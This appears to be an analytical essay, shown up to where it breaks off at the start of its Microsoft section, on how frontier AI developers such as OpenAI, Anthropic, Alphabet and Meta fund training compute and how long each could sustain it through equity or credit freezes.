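# Which frontier AI developers could keep funding training runs through an investment drought

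## What training costs and how a shortage of capital would reach it

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of the rocket maker SpaceX) and half a dozen Chinese firms also train large models. Training means running huge amounts of text, code and images through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips at once, while software adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its answers. The industry calls the use of these chips *compute*, and it is the largest expense for a company that does little besides AI.

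In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that hardware and energy costs for the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They warned that developers will struggle to raise enough capital to stay on this trend unless investors believe the returns will justify the expense.

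Some developers fund training with profits from older businesses such as advertising, while others rely on AI sales, new shares, loans, or deals with their chip suppliers. In an investment drought, the outside money stops. How long a developer could keep training without it depends first on what the developer is paying for.

### What a developer pays for

The run that produces the model a company releases is usually called the *final training run*. A developer does a great deal of computing before that run starts. It trains small models to see which ideas still work at larger scale, generates artificial data to train on, and trains some models that it never releases. *Research compute* covers all of this, including final runs.

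*Inference* means running a finished model to answer users. Customers pay for inference but not for research compute, a difference that matters in a drought. Staff are another cost. Cottier and colleagues studied four older models in detail, among them OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that researchers' pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing them. Hardware made up 47% to 67%, and energy only 2% to 6%.

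The best-known estimate of how much research compute goes on final runs is for OpenAI in 2024, which is dated but useful for its proportions. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the costs and inputs of AI. Epoch began with press reports of documents that OpenAI's investors had received that September. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the accounts spread the cost over that period. Epoch assumed a two-year spread, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute. It then added training and research together, because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between them, and reached a total of $5 billion.

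Epoch estimated the cost of each model's final run separately. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied a likely number of Nvidia H100 chips (40,000 to 100,000) by a likely duration (90 to 165 days) and a rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip per hour). The low values together give about $130 million, and the high ones about $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into dollars. Its central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of the $5 billion spent on research compute. Even the high figure for GPT-4.5 is only a quarter of that $5 billion, so the estimates could be well off and final runs would still account for a minority of the spending. The $5 billion figure is less reliable, because it comes from second-hand documents that include a projection for the last quarter of the year.

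One company in one year is thin evidence. In January 2026, however, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares on the Hong Kong exchange and had to publish what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used those disclosures to repeat the exercise. They estimated the operations behind each released model and converted them as follows:

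cost of a run = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The share of peak performance that chips reach matters because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assumed a share of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and repeated the calculation thousands of times with different values to see how much the result changed. The estimated share of research compute used for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

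MiniMax's share may be higher because a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many of the experiments, and spend more of its budget on training the models it releases. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is similar to OpenAI's. And about 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Three companies are too few to show whether those catching up spend proportionally less on experiments, but at all three, most research compute goes to something other than released models.

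Epoch AI has also compared spending on research compute with other costs at three developers. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections near the end of 2025, and the Chinese developers' come from their listing documents.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
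| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | in the line above | 86 | 48 |
| All costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute as a share of all costs | 42% | 45% | 59% |

Research compute was the largest item at all three. At Anthropic it took nearly as much as the whole of revenue, at MiniMax more than two and a half times as much, and at Z.ai almost seven times. (The staff figures include pay in shares, which costs a company no cash, so the drain on the bank account was somewhat smaller than the table implies.)

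A developer can therefore afford one final run long after it can no longer afford its whole *training roadmap*, which is its planned sequence of new models and the computing power it expects to use for them. Suppose final runs take a tenth to a quarter of research compute. A developer could then lose three quarters of its research budget and still, on paper, pay for every final run it had planned. Those runs would be poor, because the developer could not have paid for the experiments meant to improve them. But it could still release a new model, so outsiders would learn little from a release during a drought about whether the developer's roadmap was intact.

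### How fast the bill grows

Anthropic and OpenAI now spend far more on compute than they did in 2024. In November 2026 Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year from a higher base, and the company has committed to around $50 billion for 2026. These totals include both research and inference, and inference has grown along with sales, so the 2024 proportions can't be assumed to hold.

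At this pace of growth, a developer can fall behind its plan without cancelling anything. Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, so a developer that holds its spending level would have half the compute it planned after six months, a quarter after a year and a sixteenth after two years. At threefold growth, it would have a ninth after two years. The fall in capability would be gentler than these fractions, because chips and software keep improving and a level budget buys more each year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described costs as plummeting for that reason, while total spending kept climbing because usage grew even faster. Rivals with money would benefit from the same cheaper computing, though.

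### Cash, equipment and promises

*Operating cash flow* is the cash a business takes in from customers minus the cash it spends on day-to-day running costs. *Capital expenditure* is the cash it spends on things that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Most of the spending on an AI data centre is capital expenditure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* collects estimates that put a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. It differs from profit because accountants spread the price of a chip over the years of its use, so a company can report a profit in a year when it spent more cash than it took in.

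Where training appears in a developer's accounts depends on who owns the chips. OpenAI owned hardly any in 2024 and rented from cloud companies, so its training counted as a running cost and lowered its operating cash flow. Google and Meta buy large numbers of chips for themselves, so most of their training spending counts as capital expenditure, which is partly why their operating cash flow looks so strong. Free cash flow is a fairer comparison because it subtracts capital expenditure, but outsiders still cannot see how much of an owner's equipment is used for research rather than for serving advertisements or cloud customers. For example, Epoch estimated that the compute available to Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 chips.

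*Annualised revenue*, also called a run rate, is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so it overstates what a growing company took in over the past year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. If the growth was steady, OpenAI took in about $24 billion over those twelve months, and it has to pay its bills out of that smaller amount.

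Developers also sign *compute commitments*, contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in the future. If a commitment is non-cancellable, the developer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and stretching to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). But only $70.7 billion of that fell due in the twelve months after September, and not all the commitments are firm. In *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter analysis of an earlier version of the filing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted $213.8 billion of commitments that depended on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that someone had a right to terminate. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX under agreements that either side will be able to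 end on 90 days' notice. The relevant figure for surviving a drought is the total of firm payments due while it lasts, which is usually far below the headline figure.

Suppliers are often investors as well. In a *compute-for-equity deal*, a chip or cloud company invests in a developer that buys its products, or receives the developer's shares. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic, have invested in it and are customers for its models. This money can look like a sale to one party and an investment to the other. It counts as new capital here because it stops when the supplier no longer wants the shares.

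A developer can also rely on debt that another company takes on. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traced how lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic would use. Anthropic signed a five-year lease, and a company created for the purpose borrowed against it to buy the chips as they arrive. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and if Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers part of their loss. Loans for data centres brought the total debt to nearly $50 billion, for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. The paper concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute.

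That is a fair reading of a year when lenders were eager, but it is weaker evidence about a credit drought, because the arrangement needs new lenders for each batch of equipment. A drought would therefore affect even a developer that had never borrowed in its own name. The company meant to buy its next chips would be unable to borrow the money, so the developer would not get them.

### A test for every developer

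The usual way to sort the developers, by the source of their money, is a reasonable starting hypothesis, but there are already reasons to doubt its account of both groups. On this view, Google, Meta and Microsoft train from profits and would barely notice a drought, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI live on new capital and would be in trouble within a year or two. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position are drawing on savings or borrowing, however profitable they are. Anthropic, by Forlini's account of its prospectus, took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. It also has staff and other costs, but its finances are still very different from those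 of the company in the table above.

Three imagined droughts put the hypothesis to work. Each lasts 24 months, and none is a forecast.

- In an *equity freeze*, no developer can sell new shares, but strong borrowers can still borrow.
- In a *full freeze*, no developer can sell shares or borrow.
- In a *full freeze with falling demand*, AI revenue also drops by 30%.

*Runway* is the number of months a developer can cover its cash shortfall from money it already holds. *Training cover* is operating cash flow before research compute, divided by the cost of research compute. The business pays for its own training when this ratio is above 1 and relies on outside money for part of it when the ratio is below 1. For a developer that owns its chips, the cost of research compute has to include capital expenditure on research, which usually has to be estimated.

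A hypothetical developer collects $30 billion a year from customers. It spends $12 billion on inference and $8 billion on staff and everything else except research compute. That leaves $10 billion towards research compute, which costs $25 billion. The company rents all its chips, so it has no capital expenditure, and it has $30 billion in the bank.

The company's training cover is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4. It runs short by $15 billion a year, so its $30 billion would last 24 months and run out just as a full freeze ended. If it cancelled $9 billion of research compute, the shortfall would drop to $6 billion a year and the money would last 60 months. It would then survive easily but could not keep to its roadmap, because it would have $16 billion a year for research instead of the planned $25 billion, which it probably meant to keep increasing. It could still afford final runs at a tenth of the original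 budget, or $2.5 billion.

Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way (billions of dollars a year, except in the last two columns):

| | Receipts | Inference | Staff and other | Research compute | Shortfall | Training cover | Runway in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 30 | 12 | 8 | 25 | 15 | 0.40 | 24 |
| Cancels 9 of research compute | 30 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 0.63 | 60 |
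| Receipts fall 30%, inference costs fall too | 21 | 8.4 | 8 | 25 | 20.4 | 0.18 | 18 |
| Receipts fall 30%, inference costs are fixed by contract | 21 | 12 | 8 | 25 | 24 | 0.04 | 15 |
| The same, and cancels 9 of research compute | 21 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 24 |
| Moves 6 from research to inference and sells it all | 45 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 0 | 1.00 | no limit |

If demand falls but contracted payments stay fixed, a cut that would have given the company five years of runway gives it only two. Contracts can also limit the cut itself. If $20 billion of the research compute were non-cancellable, the company could save at most $5 billion, and its runway would be three years instead of five.

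Much the same chips can often run either research or inference, so a developer with customers waiting can shift computing capacity from research to paid use. In the last row, moving $6 billion this way closes the gap completely, provided that customers buy 50% more at the same price. That assumption was plausible in April 2026, when Axios reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. If demand fell during a funding freeze, no customers would be waiting for the extra capacity, and the developer would lose this option when it most needed it.

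Calculating runway also means assuming that spending stays level, but in this industry it does not. If every line of the invented company's budget triples in the second year, including receipts, training cover stays at 0.4. But the shortfall rises to $45 billion a year, and the money runs out in month 16. A fast-growing developer with cover below 1 needs more outside money each year, even when everything goes to plan.

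To assess a real company, we need to know how it funds training now, which payments it has committed to and cannot cancel, what it could cut and how much of its roadmap it would lose by doing so, and what would happen to it in each of the three freezes.

### Markets in late 2026

None of the freezes had begun by early December 2026, but investors had become nervous and borrowing had become expensive. On 2 November the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, fell into its third correction of the year (a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak). In MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026), the strategist Steve Sosnick said this was because people were questioning their assumptions about AI. AI shares sank again after the midterm elections, on fears that Democratic gains would slow the building of data centres, as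 Almazora (2026) reported in *Markets plunge* on 5 November. By the end of the month the index was about 13% below its October peak, though still up about 7% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). On 4 December, reports emerged that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck near $50 billion for two months. Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 12.2% that day while Anthropic gained 4.1%, and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* quoted an analyst who saw demand shifting between developers more than collapsing. The US government was paying 5.02% to borrow for ten years,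 and traders put the odds of a further rise in interest rates the following week at about 95%. In the chip financing that Epoch described in August, lenders had asked 5.75% on the largest portion, which Broadcom backed, and 8.5% on the riskier portion without its backing. One investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble", but some developers could still raise money by selling shares. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in November, while OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round, as Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* on 2 December, relaying the newspaper's reporting.

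## Alphabet and Meta: advertising profits, record building and new borrowing

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, are the usual examples of developers that can fund training from profits. But in the third quarter of 2026, both spent more on chips and buildings than their operations brought in. They are still very profitable, and neither is short of money, but their building plans now rely on outside capital. In a drought they would have to shrink those plans, and the effect on their AI models would depend on what they cut.

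### The third-quarter accounts

Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash in the quarter, and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). It was the second quarter in a row of negative free cash flow. The cash figures for Meta come from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). The advertising figures come from *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

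| Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 127.6 | 64.6 |
| of which advertising | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| Net profit | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 51.4 | 34.9 |
| Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow | 121% | 106% |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | −2.1 |
| Free cash flow a year earlier | +24.5 | +10.6 |
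| Planned capital expenditure, all of 2026 | 195 to 205 | 135 to 145 |

Alphabet could report a large profit and a cash shortfall together because its accounts charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation for the quarter, while it paid out $51.4 billion for new equipment. There was a second reason. Operating profit rose 30% on the year but operating cash flow fell 13%, mainly because $17.4 billion went into such things as unpaid customer bills, taxes and stocks of goods. Inventory alone grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. (Google now sells complete systems built on its own AI chips, called TPUs, which may explain part of the rise, though Alphabet did not say so.)

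Some of that money will probably come back, but the third quarter's operating cash flow was almost exactly the average for the first nine months of 2026, when Alphabet's operations brought in $127.1 billion, or $42.4 billion a quarter. Spending, by contrast, rose from $35.7 billion in the first quarter to $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third.

Alphabet raised far more than it needed to fill the gap. In the quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, sold $12.4 billion of shares, and bought back no stock. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. Its shares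 fell more than 11% in after-hours trading after the results, cutting the company's value by over $280 billion.

Meta raised less. It has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026), and has stopped buying back its own shares, on which it spent $26.3 billion in 2025. Its operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026), but its costs included a $9.9 billion charge for settling lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Meta may not have paid all of that yet, because a charge lowers profit when it is recorded, even if the cash is paid later.

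The $34.9 billion of capital expenditure includes repayments on finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. It excludes the computing capacity that Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave under large deals signed since late 2025, because rent counts as a running cost. It also excludes data-centre ventures that stay off Meta's balance sheet. In October 2025 Meta announced a $27 billion venture for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, 80% owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture owns the buildings and rents them to Meta, which guarantees part of their value in case it leaves early. Meta's free cash flow therefore understates how much its expansion relies on outside money, and in a full freeze nobody could fund another Hyperion.

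### How much each would have to cut

A company that can't raise money and doesn't want to spend its savings has to bring capital expenditure down to its operating cash flow. The cut this requires is

cut = 1 − (operating cash flow ÷ planned capital expenditure)

For Alphabet in the third quarter, that is 1 − 42.3 ÷ 51.4, or 18%. For Meta it is 6%. The table repeats the calculation, in billions of dollars, for the rest of 2026 and for 2027. In all but one row, it assumes operating cash flow stays at the third-quarter pace. It leaves out dividends and the repayment of old debt, which would make the cuts larger, and savings, which would make them smaller.

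| | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 18% |
| Alphabet, fourth quarter, low end of plan | 42.3 | 63.0 | 33% |
| Alphabet, fourth quarter, high end of plan | 42.3 | 73.0 | 42% |
| Alphabet, 2027 | 169 | 300 | 44% |
| Alphabet, 2027, if operating cash flow grows 13% | 191 | 300 | 36% |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 6% |
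| Meta, a year at the low end of the 2026 plan | 131 | 135 | 3% |
| Meta, a year at the high end of the 2026 plan | 131 | 145 | 10% |
| Meta, 2027, if spending rises by half | 131 | 210 | 38% |

The fourth-quarter rows are based on Alphabet's own plan. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so even the low end of its target for the year left $63 billion to spend in the fourth quarter. If it kept to that plan, it was well past the 18% figure when the quarter began.

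The $300 billion figure for 2027 is less well supported. Gerut and 凤凰网 both report it as Alphabet's expectation, but Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said only that spending would increase significantly and that details would come with the fourth-quarter results. Operating cash flow grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026, and it would have to grow by 77% to cover $300 billion.

Meta has given no spending figure for 2027, so its last row assumes Alphabet's growth rate. A second estimate can be made from three scenarios that Meta's managers showed its board in May, all of which involved raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as autumn 2026. On the mildest reading, Meta would need to raise $200 billion over three years, or $67 billion a year. It would then be spending about $198 billion a year with $131 billion coming in, and would have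 to cut spending by 34% if it couldn't raise the difference. The two estimates are close, though both are guesses. They suggest that Meta's plans would leave it about as short of money as Alphabet, even though it looks much healthier on its third-quarter accounts.

Both firms' cash flow also depends on staff accepting shares instead of cash. Alphabet paid $8.6 billion this way in the third quarter, and Meta $21 billion over nine months. If a fall in the share price forced them to pay all of it in cash, Alphabet's required cut at third-quarter spending would rise from 18% to about 34%, and Meta's from 6% to 26%. They would not have to replace all of it, but good AI researchers have other offers, and a long market slump would make shares a poor way to keep them.

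A 44% cut would mean abandoning Alphabet's planned growth, but would still leave it $169 billion a year for new equipment. That is nearly twice the roughly $91 billion it spent in 2025, when it trained frontier models without difficulty.

### How much of the building is for AI models

If Google and Meta cut capital expenditure, they would add new chips more slowly, but they could keep training on most of their existing equipment for the price of electricity, maintenance and staff. A developer that rents its computing would have to keep paying rent.

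Their AI laboratories also use less than half of that equipment, on current estimates. Meta Superintelligence Labs builds the Muse models, including Muse Wonder, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, described as the company's first frontier model. Epoch AI estimated how many equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip each laboratory was using for research and inference combined in December 2025. Its median estimate was 1.58 million for DeepMind and 996,000 for Meta's laboratory, with a 90% range of 606,000 to 1.64 million for the latter. Google owned roughly 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

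At Google, about half of all computing for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies. That half includes running Gemini for business customers, which Epoch counts as DeepMind's use. DeepMind shares the other half with systems that rank search results, videos and advertisements. At Meta, frontier AI competes for chips mainly with recommender systems, the large models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates put the split at about half and half in mid-2025, before Zuckerberg promised the new laboratory more computing.

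The estimates of training cover below assume that each laboratory gets the same share of new equipment as it had of the company's chips at the end of 2025, and that everything it uses counts as research. The second assumption overstates the cost, because some of those chips serve users. The estimates use annual spending of $200 billion for Alphabet and $140 billion for Meta.

| | Share of parent's chips | Implied yearly cost, billions of dollars | Training cover |
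|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, median estimate | 32% | 63 | 2.7 |
| Google DeepMind, top of Epoch's range | 51% | 102 | 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, median estimate | 43% | 61 | 2.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, top of Epoch's range | 71% | 100 | 1.3 |

Cover stays above 1 in every row. If Alphabet spent $300 billion, its cover would fall to 1.8, or to 1.1 at the top of Epoch's range. Meta's figures are less certain than Google's because Meta's laboratory also uses rented chips and has probably gained a larger share of the total during 2026.

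These ratios rest on the large assumption that research gets the cash first. Under Alphabet's 2027 plan, protecting DeepMind's share in full would use $95 billion of the $169 billion available, leaving $74 billion for everything else instead of the planned $205 billion, a cut of nearly two thirds. If Alphabet spread the cut evenly, DeepMind would get about $54 billion of new equipment, 15% less than at the 2026 rate. Its stock of chips would still grow, but more slowly than planned. A rival that could still afford fourfold growth would pull ahead, though in a full freeze there might be no such rival.

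### Contracts that limit the cut

The main objection to this arithmetic is that Alphabet has already promised to buy much of the equipment. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for things like chips, servers, electricity and video rights. A further $130.5 billion is for data-centre and energy leases that haven't started. Spread evenly over six years, the purchase commitments alone would come to $154 billion a year, most of Alphabet's operating cash flow. That overstates the problem somewhat, since electricity and video rights are running costs already deducted from operating cash flow. Still, the commitments suggest that Alphabet couldn't simply stop buying chips when a freeze began and would have to renegotiate, delay deliveries or pay penalties.

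According to the same filing, Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other firms' obligations on data centres and power equipment. It pays if the data centres' tenants can't, and they would be most likely to fail during a freeze.

Google Cloud's customers also have contracts, which made up most of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of agreed but not yet earned revenue. One of those customers is Anthropic, in which Google is also an investor. A cloud customer whose servers don't arrive can complain, claim compensation or leave, whereas nobody outside Alphabet has a contract for the next Gemini model. In a shortage, Alphabet would therefore be under pressure to serve customers first and let research wait, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the cover ratio.

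I expect management would resist that pressure up to a point, if only because much of what Google Cloud sells is Gemini. But the pressure is a better reason to worry about DeepMind than the size of the cash shortfall.

### Google's chips and cloud against Meta's single business

Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). With this cloud business, Alphabet can rent more chips to customers when cash is short or give them to DeepMind when customers are scarce, a choice Meta lacks. Alphabet designs its own chips and sells them as systems, so it depends less than others on Nvidia's prices. S&P Global (2026) noted that strong demand has led Alphabet to rent extra capacity from other cloud companies at higher cost. Ending those rentals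 would be an obvious early saving, once the contracts allowed it. About 60% of Alphabet's 2026 spending plan goes on servers and 40% on data centres and networking, and it could postpone an unfinished building for a year with little immediate effect on training.

Meta earned 98% of its revenue from advertising. It has no cloud business comparable to Alphabet's to absorb spare chips, so it can use them only for the recommendation systems that bring in its income or for its AI laboratory, which brings in little. Meta has argued that its AI spending already helps advertising by improving recommendations and holding people's attention longer. That is plausible for spending on the recommendation systems, but the case is weaker for a frontier model, which would be an obvious target for investors who wanted Meta to cut spending.

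### Who can overrule the founders

Shareholders cannot force that cut. Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but holds 60.6% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect every director by himself, as Gerut (2026) explained in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. If he wants to keep training through a slump, unhappy investors can do little beyond selling their shares or going to court.

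The same control makes it harder for Meta to raise money. Selling ordinary shares dilutes Zuckerberg's vote, and he told a committee of independent directors that he would not support a large sale that did so, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. By one calculation in the company's filing, Meta could have raised about $700 billion before he lost his majority, so the limit came more from his preference than from necessity. After eight months and 33 meetings, during which the committee discussed resigning, the two sides agreed on a new class of non-voting shares. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) records that entities holding 56.1% of the votes, all of them Zuckerberg's, approved it in writing the day before the announcement, without a shareholder meeting. Some shareholders have since sued to block the plan, as Dina (2026)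 reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*.

The committee said it was acting now because Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were using up the money that investors had to offer. The new shares will not exist until 19 January 2027, so an equity freeze that began in December would come just before Meta could use them to raise capital.

Alphabet has had non-voting shares since 2014, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have kept a narrow majority of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so protecting DeepMind against the wishes of other shareholders would require both to agree, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to carry out the decision. Meta's training depends on Zuckerberg's judgement. He can protect it for as long as he remains convinced of its value, but he could also end it faster than anyone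 at Alphabet could end DeepMind's.

### A slump in advertising

These cash-flow figures don't account for a fall in advertising revenue, which is a danger for both companies. If that revenue dropped by 10%, Google's payments to partners that send it traffic fell in proportion, and all other costs stayed the same, Alphabet would lose $6.6 billion of cash a quarter before tax and Meta $6.3 billion. At third-quarter spending, the required spending cut would rise from 18% to 30% at Alphabet and from 6% to 24% at Meta. A 20% drop would raise it to 43% at Alphabet and 42% at Meta. Meta would lose its apparent lead because nearly the same dollar loss is much larger relative to its size.

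No such slump had started by December. Meta's advertising revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, and it forecast total revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion for the fourth. Google's position is less clear. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% that analysts had expected. Investors fear that people who get a full answer from an AI system no longer click on advertisements. Paid clicks on Google's own sites grew 8% in the third quarter, against 11% for the first nine months, while the price per click rose 4% in both periods. The slowdown therefore came from clicks rather than prices, which fits that fear. But Pichai said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. Faster growth in searches and slower growth in clicks could mean that AI answers are displacing advertisements,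 or that people now ask Google many questions that no advertiser would pay for.

If AI answers do reduce search advertising revenue, Alphabet would have less money for training but a stronger reason to train models, since people would take their questions to whoever had the best one. Search advertising would probably shrink over years, giving Google time to sell subscriptions and place advertisements in its AI products. A recession would cut advertising much faster and would give shareholders a better argument for reducing AI spending first.

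### The three freezes

Alphabet could keep spending through an equity freeze. Its bond sales in the third quarter were three times its cash shortfall. The $300 billion plan would leave it short by $131 billion a year, and borrowing at the third-quarter pace would bring in $115 billion a year. Two years of such shortfalls would take its long-term debt to nearly $390 billion, about 2.4 times its current annualized operating profit. Lenders might well charge higher interest, but a company this profitable should still be able to borrow. Meta could no longer raise money by selling new shares, so it would have to borrow or slow its spending. At its third-quarter spending rate, the shortfall is only $8.5 billion a year, so the training roadmap would be safe, but the larger plans shown to the board in May would be in doubt.

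A full freeze would force the cuts in the table. Alphabet would have to cut its 2027 plan towards $169 billion, plus whatever it took from savings, while arguing with suppliers over its commitments and repaying any bonds that came due. DeepMind could keep its chips and add more, though probably fewer than planned. If Meta went ahead with $210 billion of spending, its $82 billion of cash and securities would last about a year. To make that money last the full 24 months, Meta would have to cut spending by 18%, to $172 billion a year. Both companies would keep releasing frontier models, but their computing capacity would grow less than planned.

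If demand for AI falls as well, Alphabet and Meta face different risks. Google Cloud's revenue is a rough upper limit on the AI revenue that Alphabet could lose. A 30% fall in that revenue, with no saving in costs, would take $9.2 billion a quarter from Alphabet's operating cash flow, leaving $132 billion a year, 56% below the 2027 plan. Any calls on its guarantees would reduce that further. But departing customers would free up chips, which Alphabet could give to DeepMind for research when it could afford fewer new machines. Meta has almost no AI revenue to lose, since everything it sells apart from advertising brought in only $1.5 billion in the quarter. Its risk is that the same downturn reaches advertisers. If advertising revenue fell 20%, Meta would have about $81 billion a year for equipment, before drawing on savings. The laboratory's share at 2026 spending levels is around $61 billion,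 so Meta could still pay for it in full if Zuckerberg were willing to stop most other building.

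## Microsoft and Amazon: cloud profits and their own models

Microsoft and Amazon make most of their AI money by renting out computing and reselling other developers' models. Both also train their own models, which in December 2026 were still behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could pay for frontier training through all three freezes, but might not choose to, because it could instead rent the same chips to whichever developers still had money.

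### What each can pay

Microsoft still covers its building programme with cash from its operations, while Alphabet, Meta and Amazon no longer do. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion in cash in the quarter to September 2026. The company paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, which left free cash flow of $18.6 billion. Its headline capital expenditure is higher, at $45.2 billion, because it includes finance leases and counts equipment when it arrives, even if Microsoft pays later.

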